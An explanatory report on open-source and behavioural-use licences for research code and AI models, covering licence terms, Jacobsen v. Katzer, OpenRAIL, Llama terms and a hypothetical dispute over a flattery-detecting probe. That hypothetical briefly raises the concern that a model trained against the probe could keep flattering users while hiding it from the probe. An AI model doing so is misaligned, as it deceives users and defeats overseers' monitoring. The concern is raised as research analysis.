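# Reusing open research code when its author objects: licences, disclosure and publication norms

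## Published code, its author and the people who reuse it

Open research code is software that researchers publish with their findings so that others can check the work, run the code on new problems and build on it. In the licence, the copyright owner sets out what others may do with the code. A permissive licence, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, allows almost any use as long as the user keeps the copyright notices. A copyleft licence, such as the GNU General Public License (GPL), also requires anyone who distributes a changed version to do so on the same terms.

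Neither kind of licence lets an author choose what the code may be used for, so authors sometimes see their work used in ways they oppose. In Stack Overflow's *can you stop your open source project from being used for evil* (2022), a researcher describes interviewing the developers of an open-source tool for making deepfakes, videos that put one person's face on another person's body. Most deepfakes found online are pornography of women who never consented. One developer said it was not possible to stop people from using the tool in objectionable ways.

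In this report, the original author is the person or group that published the code or method, and a reuser is anyone who runs it, changes it or builds on it. An objection is a statement by the original author that a particular use is unwelcome, whether or not the objection has a legal basis. Sometimes the original author's employer owns the copyright, and then only the employer can grant or refuse a licence.

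### The layers of a published result

A published machine-learning result usually includes an idea, a paper that explains it and code that implements it. Often it also includes model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) and the data used to produce them. Different rules govern each of these, so permission to copy the code does not by itself cover the data, and a reuser who wants only the idea may need no permission.

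Much of this follows from TRIPS, the intellectual property treaty that binds members of the World Trade Organization. The treaty's text, as given in the Japan Patent Office's *TRIPS Agreement*, extends copyright protection to expression but not to "ideas, procedures, methods of operation or mathematical concepts as such". Anyone may therefore carry out a published method without infringing copyright, provided they don't copy the authors' text or code. The owner of a patent on a process, however, can stop other people from using it even if they write their own code. An author has this power only after obtaining a patent, which requires an application and an invention that is new, inventive and capable of industrial use.

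| Layer | Position under copyright | Licence that White, Osborne and colleagues (2024), in *The Model Openness Framework*, recommend |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Idea or method | Outside copyright | None |
| Paper text | Protects the wording | Creative Commons, such as CC BY |
| Code | Protects it as a literary work | An approved open-source licence, such as MIT |
| Model weights | Unsettled | An open-data licence |
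| Data | Protects a creative selection or arrangement, but not the data themselves | An open-data or Creative Commons licence |

White and colleagues argue that model weights are data, which makes software licences a poor fit for them, although developers routinely release weights under MIT or Apache 2.0. They call the result an untested legal grey area. White (2025), in *The Open Source Legacy and AI’s Licensing Challenge*, made the same argument in support of a new licence, OpenMDW, which covers a whole model release with one text. In August 2026, Dolan (2026), in *For Approval*, submitted version 1.1 of OpenMDW to the Open Source Initiative, the body that approves open-source licences. He wrote that the existing approved licences might not explicitly grant rights over model parameters. White and Dolan both work for the Linux Foundation, which looks after OpenMDW and so has an interest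 in stressing the shortcomings of existing licences. Many releases have no licence at all. White and colleagues cite a count of Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models, in which 64.67% of models and 72.13% of datasets were unlicensed.

### Why reuse is the default

Two traditions explain why reusers seldom think they have to ask. The older one comes from science.

In *The Normative Structure of Science*, Merton (1942) described four norms that he thought scientists hold themselves to, including "communism", by which he meant common ownership. Scientists now tend to call it "communality" because of the political associations of Merton's word, as BITSS's *Merton’s norms and the Scientific Ethos* explains. Merton wrote that scientific findings are "a product of social collaboration and are assigned to the community". Because discoverers build on earlier findings, they can claim only recognition.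 Boyle's law keeps Boyle's name, but the customs of science give a discoverer no "special rights of use and disposition". The same norm requires scientists to publish. Merton's example is Henry Cavendish, who kept important discoveries to himself. Even people who admired his talent and modesty disapproved.

On this account the original author of a method can demand credit for it but can't veto its use. Merton was writing about findings, however, and extending his norms to code needs a separate argument, because a program is also a tool that somebody built and may have to maintain. He also inferred the norms indirectly, from scientists' habits and writings and from their indignation when a colleague broke the rules, and later critics answered him with lists of counternorms. More important for a dispute over harmful use, the communal norm concerns who owns a finding, and none of the other three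 (universalism, disinterestedness and organised scepticism) deals with what people then do with it. In a footnote added after the war, Merton remarked that Hiroshima had jolted many more scientists into thinking about the social consequences of their work.

The second tradition comes from programmers and addresses purposes directly. The Free Software Foundation, founded in 1985, campaigns for software that its users control. The GNU Project's *What is Free Software?* sets out the foundation's definition as four freedoms. The first, called freedom 0, is "The freedom to run the program as you wish, for any purpose". The page explains that "it is the user's purpose that matters, not the developer's purpose". The licence also may not require users to communicate with the developer about what they are doing.

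The Open Source Initiative's founders, who adopted the term "open source" in 1998, supported the same kind of software for more practical reasons. Criterion 6 in the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) rules out any licence that would "restrict anyone from making use of the program in a specific field of endeavor", and gives business and genetic research as examples. The drafters' stated reason was mostly commercial, since they wanted to stop licence terms that would shut companies out, but the rule applies much more widely. The Open Source Initiative says in its FAQ that an author cannot stop "evil people" from using a program.

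Both definitions are tests for licences, not laws. A copyright owner can still publish code under terms that forbid weapons work, for example, but can't properly call it free software or open source.

Richard Stallman, who founded the Free Software Foundation, gives the fullest defence of the rule in *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them*. He points out that people disagree about which activities are wrong. If every developer wrote their own ethics into a licence, a computer system would contain hundreds of components with different prohibitions, and a user would have to check them all before each task. He expects that most users would give up and buy proprietary software. He also thinks such conditions are wrong in themselves, because they give developers power over other people's activities. He compares them to selling a pen on condition that the buyer write only certain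 things.

I find the first argument the stronger of the two, and it would be

 hard to answer even for someone who thinks developers deserve more say. A single research library with one forbidden use would burden nobody much, but thousands of them would. The pen comparison is weaker for research code. Stallman's other examples are a text editor, a compiler and a kernel, which serve almost any task, whereas a research library may have one purpose its author had in mind and one obvious misuse. He does leave developers some control, since they decide which features to write. That control is slight once the code is out, because anyone with the source can add the missing feature.

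Some programmers reject the rule outright. The essay *I don't want my software to kill people* argues that authors who give their work away should have the right to restrict its use. It argues that open licences already attach conditions to copying and sharing, so adding a condition about killing people would be a small step. The disagreement is about whether authors can set moral limits on code they give to the public without spoiling it as a common resource.

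### What can still constrain a reuser

An open licence removes one obstacle to reuse and leaves several others standing. They fall into three kinds: legal, institutional and moral.

Legal constraints are those a court can enforce, including the licence, copyright, patents and other laws. Stallman notes that freedom 0, the freedom to run a program for any purpose, does not protect someone who uses a free program to commit fraud. It also does not exempt anyone from export controls. The Open Source Initiative allows a licence to remind users of those controls, but not to make compliance with them a condition.

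Institutional constraints come from organisations that the reuser depends on. A journal or conference can reject a paper, a hosting site can remove a repository, and an employer can forbid a project, without showing that anyone broke the law. White and colleagues mention two such mechanisms in passing: the reproducibility checklist of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and the ethics review boards inside AI laboratories. The two can conflict, since a reproducibility checklist encourages researchers to release more and an ethics board may ask them to release less.

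Moral constraints are reasons that apply even without enforcement, such as the risk of harm to other people or the duty to be honest about whose work one has used. Merton's norm is also a moral constraint, because he thought that scientists follow their norms partly because the norms work and partly because scientists believe them "right and good". An author who objects to a harmful use is therefore setting one moral consideration against another, and the licence doesn't determine which should prevail. Freedom 0 means that the licence may not require a user to contact the developer, but it doesn't settle whether a researcher ought to do so anyway.

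### Interpretability and alignment

Interpretability is research into what happens inside a trained model and why it gives the outputs it does. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers, called activations, which people can't understand just by reading them. A probe is a simple tool for extracting information from activations. To build one, a researcher collects the activations for a set of answers that people have labelled, say as flattering or frank, and fits a small classifier to separate the two groups. A common classifier computes w·h + b, where h is the list of activations and w and b are numbers learned from the labelled examples. A high result counts as a sign of flattery. If the probe also works on new examples, the activations contain information that distinguishes flattering answers from frank ones, but this doesn't prove that the model uses that information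 to generate its answers.

Alignment is research into making AI systems act as their developers or users intend. One of its standard tools is a reward model. People mark the better of two answers, and the reward model learns to predict their choices so that it can score answers nobody has looked at. Developers then adjust the weights of the model that produces the answers to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score is the training signal, the number that training is meant to raise or lower. A probe also produces a number for each answer, so a developer can use it as a training signal without altering it.

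### An invented case

In a hypothetical case, Group A publishes a paper on reading a trait, readiness to flatter the user, from a language model's activations. With the paper, A releases a probe library under the MIT licence. In the README, the file that visitors to a code repository see first, A asks that nobody use the library as a training signal, because a model trained against the probe might keep flattering users but learn to hide it from the probe. Group B wants to use the library for this kind of training. A hears of the plan and objects by email.

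The request in A's README is an intended-use statement, a description of what the work is for that isn't part of the licence. The MIT licence lists no forbidden purposes. B could also write its own probe from the description in the paper, without using A's code, since copyright doesn't cover the method. A has no authority over B's employer, the conference where B hopes to publish or the site that hosts B's code, though A could complain to any of them.

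The moral question is harder. B now has a direct request from the people who did the work, and knows their reason for it. The reason is partly a prediction about what training will do to a model, and B's experiment might test that prediction.

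## Finding out what an open licence permits

Before B weighs A's reasons for objecting, it has to know what A has already permitted. Most of the answer is in the repository, and a reuser can usually find it without a lawyer by reading the licence first, then the signs of who owns the code, then the terms of anything bundled with it, and finally the README. The README comes last because authors often write their wishes there in the same tone as their instructions, and a reader who starts with it can easily confuse the two.

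### The licence file and its date

The licence is normally in a file called LICENSE or COPYING at the top level of the repository. A hosting site may also show a label such as "MIT" beside the project's name, but the actual terms are in the licence text. Creative Commons, which writes the CC licences, warns that its own plain-language summary of CC BY 4.0 "is not a license and has no legal value". Individual source files sometimes carry their own notices, which may name a different licence from the one in the main licence file.

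The reuser needs the licence that applied when they copied the code. Git and similar tools keep every past state of a project, so the reuser can record the identifier of the state they copied and look up its licence file. This record matters if the owner later changes the terms. Some notices also let the recipient choose between versions of the licence. Most software under version 2 of the GPL comes with the words "or any later version", according to the Open Source Initiative's *GNU General Public License*, so the recipient may follow version 3 instead.

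### Who owns the copyright

A licence is valid only if whoever granted it had the right to do so. The copyright line at the top of the file names a holder, who may not be the researcher named on the paper. In the United States, an employer counts as the author of work that employees produce as part of their jobs. Universities have their own rules, and some claim copyright in software but let academics keep it in their papers.

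If a researcher puts an MIT licence on her employer's code without permission, anyone who reuses the code may have no valid licence. The standard licence texts leave that risk with the reuser. The Apache licence, as reprinted in SPDX's *Apache License 2.0* (2004), disclaims any warranty of title, and the MIT licence disclaims any warranty that the code infringes nobody's rights.

An objecting author can also enforce the licence or offer new terms only if they own the copyright. In a project with outside contributors, the copyright is often spread among them. Under Apache 2.0, each contributor licenses their own part, so one who later objects can't act for the others.

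### What the common licences require

Most research releases use one of a few standard licences. The comparison below follows the wording of *The MIT License* and *The 3-Clause BSD License* (both from the Open Source Initiative), Apache 2.0, version 3 of the Free Software Foundation's *GNU General Public License* (2007), and CC BY 4.0, which authors mostly use for papers and data.

| Licence | Limits on purpose | Credit and notices | Suggesting the author's approval | Withdrawal by the owner |
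| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIT | None | Keep the copyright and permission notice in copies and substantial portions | No term | No term |
| BSD 3-clause | None | Keep the notice, conditions and disclaimer, including with binary copies | No use of names to endorse or promote derived products without written permission | No term |
| Apache 2.0 | None | Pass on the licence, mark changed files, keep notices and any NOTICE file | No right to use the licensor's names or trademarks, except to describe where the work came from | Irrevocable; patent rights end if the user brings a patent suit over the work |
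| GPLv3 | None | Keep notices, mark and date changes, release distributed derivatives under the GPL with source code | The author may add a term limiting use of names for publicity | Irrevocable while the user meets the conditions |
| CC BY 4.0 | None | Give credit, link to the licence, say what changed | No suggestion that the licensor endorses the user or the use | Irrevocable |

The second column is uniform because all five are open licences. An author who wants a limit on purpose has to choose another kind.

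Most of the conditions apply when the reuser passes a copy to someone else. The GPL, which has the heaviest requirements of the five, lets people make, run and modify private versions without conditions. A laboratory that runs GPL code internally and publishes only a paper about the results therefore does not have to share its source code. The MIT condition concerns what a copy must contain, so it too requires very little of someone who only runs the program.

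The terms on endorsement come closest to what an objecting author wants. Under BSD 3-clause, the author could act against a company that used their name to advertise a product, but couldn't use the endorsement term to stop an experiment. The MIT licence has no such term, so an author who chose it would have to rely on other law, such as the law on trademarks or misleading advertising.

### Parts that come under other terms

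One licence file may not cover everything in the repository. The Apache Software Foundation notes in its FAQ that its projects may include third-party works, whose licence texts appear in the LICENSE or NOTICE file or sometimes separately. A reuser should therefore read both files to the end and check the packages that the code downloads when installed. If one of those packages is under the GPL, anyone who distributes a program built from it may have to release the whole program on GPL terms.

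Data and model weights need a separate licence check, because the MIT licence covers "this software and associated documentation files" and doesn't mention either. Many interpretability tools also need a language model, which the user downloads from someone else. The model's developer may have set conditions, including limits on what the model can be used for, even if the tool's author set none.

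### Repositories with no licence

Code published without a licence gives readers almost no permission to reuse it, though they sometimes assume they can do whatever they like with it. Copyright arises without notice or registration, and the owner keeps every right they haven't given away. The GPL's drafters wrote in section 9 that only the licence gives a recipient permission to modify or pass on the program, and that doing so without accepting the licence infringes copyright.

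Anyone may still read unlicensed code, learn the method from it and rely on copyright exceptions such as fair use. The hosting site's terms may also require people who post public code to let other users view it or fork it (make a copy they control) on the site. A researcher who posts code so that readers can check a paper has arguably agreed to let them run it for that purpose. It is unclear how far this unspoken permission extends, so a reuser who wants to build on the code should ask for a licence.

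If the owner of unlicensed code refuses permission to reuse it, the refusal has legal force. The same objection can have no legal effect if the repository included an open licence when it was released.

### Conditions, promises and requests

The main American authority on whether the terms of a free licence are enforceable is the Federal Circuit's *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a dispute over model-train software. Lawyers once doubted that such terms had much force, because the user paid nothing.

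Robert Jacobsen managed a group that wrote DecoderPro, a program for setting up the chips that control model trains. He released it free of charge under the Artistic License, which lets people copy, change and distribute the code if they mark their changes and meet one of several further requirements, such as making the changes freely available. Matthew Katzer and his company admitted that their competing program contained parts of DecoderPro. The copied files lacked the authors' names, the copyright notices, any reference to the licence file and any description of the changes.

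Jacobsen sued for copyright infringement and asked for a preliminary injunction, an order to stop the copying while the case went on. The district court refused. It found the licence "intentionally broad" and thought that breaking its terms could be a breach of contract but not an infringement. This decided the motion, because courts in that part of the country presumed irreparable harm in copyright cases but not in contract cases. A contract claim might also have been worth nothing, since both sides accepted at the appeal hearing that there might be no way to calculate damages.

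The Federal Circuit set the decision aside. Katzer had copied protected code, which is infringement on its face, and his defence was that he had a licence. That defence works only for uses within the scope of the licence, so the court had to decide whether the terms were conditions or covenants. A condition limits the permission, so someone who distributes a copy without meeting it infringes copyright. A covenant is a promise by the user, who still has permission after breaking it, and the owner can sue only over the broken promise.

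The court held that Jacobsen's terms were conditions. The Artistic License called them conditions and granted rights "provided that" the user complied, a phrase that usually creates a condition in California contract law. The judges also rejected Katzer's argument that an author who gives code away has no economic interest to protect. The notices sent users of the copied version back to Jacobsen's project, where some might contribute improvements.

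The case decided less than people sometimes claim. The Federal Circuit sent it back for the district court to reconsider the injunction, without finding that Katzer had infringed. It was also applying Ninth Circuit law, which the Ninth Circuit's own judges are free to read differently. But the reasoning carries over easily to other licences. BSD 3-clause uses "provided that", and MIT gives its permission "subject to the following conditions". Someone who distributes MIT code without its copyright notice runs much the same risk as Katzer did.

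A request is neither a condition nor a covenant. An author who writes "please don't use this for surveillance" has not narrowed the permission in the licence file, and a user who reads the request has not promised to comply. If the user goes ahead, the author has no breach of the licence to sue over. The opinion supports this indirectly, since its whole analysis depends on the exact words the owner used to grant the rights. In a footnote, the court added that American copyright law doesn't automatically protect even an author's claim to credit, and that any such protection depends on the licence's wording.

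### When an intended-use statement becomes a term

An intended-use statement can still have legal force if the owner ties it to the licence. The clearest way to do this is to add a sentence to the licence file that makes the permission subject to the restrictions in the README. A reuser should search the licence file for references to other documents and compare the file with the standard text, because some authors add a paragraph to the MIT licence without changing its title.

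It is harder to tell what is permitted when a README reads "MIT licence, for research use only" but the accompanying MIT file is unaltered. The owner may have given the full MIT permission and added a request, or may never have meant to permit commercial use. The words "without restriction" in the MIT text support the first reading, while a copyright owner's freedom to license on any terms supports the second. A company that needs certainty has to ask the owner.

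An author might also write in the README that anyone who uses the code agrees not to use it for a listed purpose. This is an attempt at a contract, which both sides must agree to. Someone who downloaded the code under the MIT licence, without clicking to accept any terms or even opening the README, has a good argument that they never agreed.

The standard licences treat added statements differently. Apache 2.0 provides for a NOTICE file of attributions, whose contents are "for informational purposes only and do not modify the License", so an author can't use it to add a restriction. GPLv3 goes further. If a program comes under the GPL with a further restriction, the recipient "may remove that term". Lawyers can disagree about whether this applies when the copyright owner added the restriction, since owners aren't bound by the licence they offer to others. Under MIT, the README is probably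 one of the "associated documentation files", so a reuser may edit or omit it as long as the copyright and permission notice stays.

### Whether the owner can take the permission back

An author who learns of an unwelcome use after release may want to cancel the licence, but the texts of Apache 2.0, the GPL and CC BY make the licence irrevocable. Microsoft released the language model WizardLM 2 under an Apache licence and soon deleted it because the company had failed to test it for toxic output. People had already downloaded and reposted it. *On the Modification and Revocation of Open Source Licenses* (Gagnon, Benjamin and colleagues, 2024) uses the case to show that deleting a model doesn't cancel its licence.

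A user who breaks the conditions of an irrevocable licence can still lose their rights. Under GPLv3, a violation ends those rights automatically. A first-time violator regains them permanently by correcting the problem within 30 days of the owner's notice. People who received copies from the violator keep their own rights even while the violator's are terminated. An author can't use these rules to stop a use merely because they dislike its purpose, since the licence sets no conditions on purpose.

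The MIT and BSD licences don't mention revocation, and the law on whether an owner can revoke them is less settled. The argument that an owner can do so starts from the ordinary rule that someone who lets another person use their property, and gets nothing in return, can usually change their mind. On this view, an MIT licence is a permission of that kind and can be withdrawn.

Gagnon and colleagues, several of whom are lawyers, take the opposite position. They describe open-source licences as enforceable contracts and write that a licensee can rely on the original terms in perpetuity. *Jacobsen v. Katzer* supports their position because the court listed several benefits that an author gets from a free release, such as reputation, market share and improvements from strangers, and a licence given in exchange for something is harder to cancel than one given for nothing. The owner would also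 have to explain to a court why it invited the public to build on the code and then sued people who did.

That position has weaknesses too. Jacobsen never tried to cancel his licence, so the court had no reason to decide whether he could. An MIT user also gives less in return than Jacobsen's users did, because the Artistic License required them to document their changes. And Gagnon and colleagues wrote their paper to propose a new class of revocable licences, which seems more necessary if existing licences can't be revoked. Their conclusion is still the safer prediction for ordinary research code, partly for a practical reason. The MIT permission extends to "any person obtaining a copy", and each of those people may sublicense the code, so cancelling one user's licence would achieve little while others kept distributing copies.

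Owners have an undisputed power to release future versions under a stricter licence, provided they own all the code or have the contributors' consent. The change doesn't affect people who keep using the old version under its original terms, though they miss later corrections and improvements.

#### Termination after 35 years

Some American authors can retract the permission they gave in an open licence, although Gagnon and colleagues write that contributors can't do so "under any circumstance". Section 203 of the Copyright Act (*Termination of transfers and licenses granted by the author* in the U.S. Code) lets authors end licences that they granted on or after 1 January 1978, including nonexclusive licences, the kind that open-source authors grant.

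According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Termination of Transfers and Licenses Under 17 U.S.C. §203*, an author may give notice of termination no earlier than 25 years after making the grant, and the termination can take effect no earlier than 35 years after the grant. If the grant covers the right of publication, the earliest termination date is instead 35 years after publication or 40 years after the grant, whichever comes first (Schofield, *Termination of Transfers and Licenses Granted by the Author*). An author who published and licensed code in 2026 could give notice in 2051 and end the licence in 2061.

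The word "irrevocable" in a licence probably doesn't remove this right. The legislative notes in CustomsMobile's *Historical and Revision Notes* explain that an author can't waive it in advance or contract it away. But the right doesn't apply to works made for hire, which include most code that employees write for a company. Congress also designed the procedure for an author who can identify the licence holder and serve notice on them, and it is unclear how an author would serve notice on everyone who ever downloaded a repository. The right has little bearing on a dispute about machine-learning code, which few people will still be running after 35 years, but it shows that even an explicit "irrevocable" has limits.

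#### Moral rights

Many countries also give authors moral rights, which protect their personal tie to their work. These typically include a right to be named and a right to object to distortions, and an author may keep them after licensing or selling the copyright. Creative Commons tells users of CC BY that moral rights may limit how they can use the material.

Moral rights are of almost no use to a programmer in the United States. The Federal Circuit quoted an earlier decision saying that American copyright law doesn't recognise them, and the limited moral rights that Congress added after that earlier decision cover certain works of visual art.

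French law is generally more generous to authors, and even lets some of them withdraw a work from circulation if they compensate the people who hold rights in it. But under article L121-7 of the Intellectual Property Code, unless a contract gives them more rights, software authors can't withdraw their work this way. Nor can they stop someone who has acquired the right to modify the program from changing it, unless the change harms the author's honour or reputation.

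A French author could try to use what remains to argue that a modified version of their library, used for a purpose they find repugnant, damages their reputation. The argument would be difficult, because the article covers changes to the program and the author's real complaint is about how it was used. If the reuser ran the library unchanged, the author would have no modification to object to.

### The probe library

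In the invented case, B finds an unaltered MIT licence in the version of A's repository that it downloaded. The copyright line names A's university. B may run the library, change it and publish the changes if it keeps the copyright and permission notice. B intends to train another developer's language model, so it also reads that developer's licence, which could forbid something A's permits.

B reads the README last. A's request there about training signals doesn't bind B, because the licence file doesn't mention the README and the README doesn't claim to change the licence. The result would be different if A had written in the licence file that permission was granted "provided that" nobody trained a model against the probe, because that wording would create a condition under the reasoning in *Jacobsen*.

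A's email doesn't change B's legal position either. It repeats the request, and A couldn't cancel the MIT licence even if an owner could, because the university owns the code. A could persuade the university to release the next version on stricter terms, but B would keep its rights in the copy it already has.

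## Licences that forbid particular uses

A's request about training signals has no legal force because A left it out of the licence. An author who foresees an unwelcome use can forbid it with a behavioural-use licence, if they own the copyright or the owner agrees. This kind of licence allows use in general but rules out listed purposes. It has to come with the first release, because it can't bind people who already hold a copy under an open licence.

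Contractor and colleagues made an early case for licences that forbid particular uses in *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020). They wanted developers to be able to limit how others repurpose their systems and to enforce those limits legally. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues observe in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (2024) that researchers who couldn't afford custom legal agreements often had to choose between releasing code without restrictions and not releasing it.

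### An OpenRAIL licence, clause by clause

The most common licences of this type are the Responsible AI Licenses, or RAILs. Those with "Open" in the name allow any use, change or redistribution, except for a list of forbidden uses. One of them is the Open RAIL-M License (the M is for "model"). BigScience (2022), the research collaboration behind the language model BLOOM, adapted it from BLOOM's licence so that other developers could use it.

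Paragraph 2 gives the user a free, worldwide and irrevocable copyright licence to copy, change and distribute the model, and paragraph 3 adds a patent licence. These terms are close to Apache 2.0, except that the permission is subject to the use limits later in the text. The definition of a derivative is broad enough to cover fine-tuned versions (copies that someone has trained further) and even a separate model trained to imitate the first from its outputs.

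Paragraph 5 forbids the uses listed in Attachment A. Unlike most conditions in an open licence, this one applies even to someone who runs the model in private. Some of the attachment's thirteen entries cover conduct that is often illegal anyway, such as exploiting minors or defaming people. Others cover conduct that may be lawful, including giving medical advice, predicting that individuals will commit crimes and posting machine-generated text without a label. Military use isn't on the list, so an author worried mainly about weapons would have to add a clause.

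Paragraph 4(a) lets anyone who distributes the model or a derivative choose different licence terms for their own version, but they must include the listed use limits as "an enforceable provision" and tell recipients about them. This duty also covers companies that offer the model as an online service. It resembles copyleft, but it requires recipients to preserve the prohibitions rather than share the source code of their changes.

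Paragraph 7 reserves the licensor's right to restrict forbidden uses remotely and calls for users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. Neither provision would do much to stop someone who runs a downloaded copy offline. No clause expressly ends the licence when a user breaks its terms.

The use limits don't extend to the source code that comes with the model. The RAIL Initiative's *From RAIL to Open RAIL* explains that BLOOM's developers had obtained the code under standard open-source terms and kept those terms. Group A publishes code, so this licence wouldn't help it, although the RAIL family includes versions for source code.

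### Vague terms and unclear enforcers

Several entries in Attachment A are hard to apply. Entry (i) forbids any use that has the effect of harming people on the basis of their predicted personality, but a developer may not know what effect a system will have until people use it. Entry (l) forbids the interpretation of medical results, and paragraph 5 counts evaluation as a use. Read literally, these terms would forbid a hospital researcher from testing the model to show that it misreads blood tests.

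In its FAQ, BigScience advises users who think a restricted use would be harmless to contact the licensor. That is reasonable if the licensor replies, but a cautious university may drop the project rather than wait. Writing narrower restrictions would help more. McDuff and colleagues found a medical clause that exempts internal research with independent oversight, and they recommend standard licences to which developers can add clauses for their own field.

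Kyle Mitchell, a lawyer who writes about software licences, thinks the larger problem is who can enforce the terms. In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary* (2023), he imagines that BigScience releases a model, another company improves it, and a stranger uses the improved version to harass him. He can't tell from the licence whether he or BigScience could sue the stranger, or whether the company would have to. Mitchell notes that paragraph 4(a) requires the limits to be made enforceable but doesn't go as far as requiring that they be enforced.

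The wording also leaves it unclear whether the limits on use are conditions or promises, a distinction that mattered in *Jacobsen v. Katzer*. Paragraph 2 makes the permission "subject to" the licence's terms, which suggests a condition, but Attachment A begins "You agree not to use", which sounds like a promise. If a court read the limits as promises, the owner might struggle to prove any loss, because a deepfake usually harms someone else.

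### The Hippocratic License and Meta's Llama terms

Ethical Source's *Hippocratic License v3.0* (2021) avoids that difficulty by stating that its ethical standards are conditions of the permission. It also goes much further than OpenRAIL, because the standards cover all of the licensee's conduct. A company that used the software only for payroll would still break the licence if it used forced labour in a factory. Authors can add optional modules, one of which excludes any entity that conducts military activities, even if it would use the software for something else.

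The licence is also meant to give people harmed through the licensee's supply chain a right to take legal action themselves. A licensee who does not remedy a violation within 30 days of notice loses all rights in the software. These terms are stronger than OpenRAIL's, but they burden ordinary users more, because each user accepts responsibility for the conduct of suppliers they may never have met.

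Anyone who clicks "I Accept" or uses Meta's Llama 3.2 language models agrees to the *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024). The licence incorporates by reference a separate acceptable use policy, which lists the forbidden uses. Meta may terminate the agreement for any breach, and the user must then delete the model.

| | Open RAIL-M | Hippocratic 3.0 | Llama 3.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
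| Subject of the limits | Thirteen uses of the model | The licensee's conduct in general | Uses listed in a separate policy |
| Duty when passing on a copy | Include the use limits in any new terms | Pass on the licence; derivatives stay under it | Provide a copy of the agreement |
| Consequence of a breach | No express termination | Loss of rights if not remedied in 30 days | Meta may terminate; the user must delete |
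| Right to sue | Unclear, in Mitchell's view | Owner and harmed third parties | No express right for third parties |
| Commercial limit | None | None in general | Companies with over 700 million monthly users need a separate licence |

None of the three meets freedom 0 or criterion 6. Ethical Source concedes in a preview of its FAQ that a strict reader might see a "willful violation" of the Open Source Definition. McDuff and colleagues warn that a developer whose project depends on GPL code may be unable to choose an OpenRAIL licence, because the GPL doesn't allow extra restrictions. They point out that developers can restrict uses of the model while releasing its code under an open licence. That works for a language model, but not for a library whose author objects to a use of the code itself.

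The licence for Meta's newest open model, Muse Glimmer, has no such limits and does not ban military use. Meta released the model under Apache 2.0 on 10 August 2026, as Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports. The developer Simon Willison welcomed the change in *Introducing Muse Glimmer* (2026), calling the older Llama licences "janky".

### How widely developers use these licences

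McDuff and colleagues counted the licences on Hugging Face in January 2024. Of 174,163 model repositories with a licence, 24.0% used a RAIL, second to Apache (38.1%) and ahead of MIT (17.5%). The RAIL share had been 1% in September 2022 and 10% in January 2023. Another 3,566 repositories used the Llama 2 licence.

McDuff and colleagues attribute much of this rapid growth to a few prominent projects and their derivatives. The image generator Stable Diffusion came with a RAIL, and people who published their own versions of it had to keep the use limits. The growth therefore doesn't mean that a quarter of developers deliberately chose to restrict their users. RAILs ranked fourth by downloads.

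The same study compared 77 clauses from seven licences and sorted them into 22 types of restriction. Almost all the licences forbade discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law, but only some restricted military use. The researchers also interviewed four people who had released projects under such licences, all of whom described a conflict between wanting to share their work and worrying about its use. These interviews can help explain why the four chose the licences, but can't show whether the licences changed anybody's behaviour. Several of the researchers had helped to develop RAILs.

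A later study of licence compliance suggests that the share has stopped growing. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) put 19.0% of the model licences they classified in April 2025 in a machine-learning category that includes licences with use limits. That share was lower than in the earlier study, but the number of models, about 115,000, was higher. The two studies group licences differently, so the comparison is rough.

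### Losing the terms downstream

Jewitt and colleagues studied what happens to licence terms when developers build on existing work. They selected 9,112 popular models on Hugging Face and searched GitHub for Python files that mentioned them. Because a file can mention a model in a comment without using it, they analysed the code to check that it loaded the model. This left 136,375 repositories using 6,999 models. They identified the repositories' licences with a scanning tool and used a set of rules to compare them with each model's licence.

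Under the rules, 128,568 of the 362,424 links between a model's licence and a repository's were in conflict, or 35.5%. In 84.9% of those conflicts, the model had a machine-learning licence and the repository had a permissive one. Only 0.4% of links from models with machine-learning licences led to a repository with the same kind of licence, compared with 25.3% for models with copyleft licences.

The data can't support Jewitt and colleagues' description of this as systemic non-compliance. A developer may put an MIT licence on their own script while the script downloads the model from Hugging Face, where the original terms still apply. Under OpenRAIL, the duty to pass on the use restrictions applies to someone who distributes the model or hosts it for others, and a script that merely names the model arguably does neither. The conflict rate also depends heavily on which compatibility rules are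 used. For the same links, it was 3.2% under a European Union table, which doesn't cover machine-learning terms in the same way, and 1.1% under a table from an earlier study. And because Jewitt and colleagues compared licence files, they couldn't tell whether anyone had put a model to a forbidden use.

Their figures do show that someone who finds an application on GitHub will seldom see the model's restrictions there. Derivative models provide better evidence of actual breaches, because publishing one usually means distributing it. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of about two million models on Hugging Face, found that licences tended to become looser from parent to derivative. Seven of the eight licences that came earliest in this sequence were Llama, Gemma or OpenRAIL variants. Google's Gemma terms require anyone who distributes a derivative to supply a copy of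 the agreement, so relabelling a derivative as MIT may well break them. The study attributes the looser licensing to market and social pressure towards openness outweighing the fear of legal action.

### A Llama model and China's military

Reuters reported in November 2024 that six Chinese researchers had fine-tuned a Llama model for military use, which Meta's terms plainly forbade (Pomfret and Pang, 2024, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*). The researchers had described the system, ChatBIT, in a paper that June. Two of their three institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of the People's Liberation Army. They built ChatBIT to gather and process intelligence and to help with operational decisions, and hoped to use it later for strategic planning and command.

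Meta's terms forbade use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". Meta's director of public policy, Molly Montgomery, told Reuters that any use by the Chinese military was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at the company, questioned how much the project had achieved, since it had added only 100,000 military dialogue records. Reuters couldn't confirm the system's capabilities, and the paper didn't say whether anyone had put it into service.

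It isn't certain which licence the researchers broke. Pomfret and Pang identify the model as Llama 2 13B and say it was released in February 2023, but Meta's *Llama 2 Community License* (2023) is dated 18 July 2023. SiliconANGLE's *Chinese researchers used Llama 13B to build chatbot optimized for military use* (2024) names the earlier Llama 13B. Meta's reply to Reuters didn't depend on the version.

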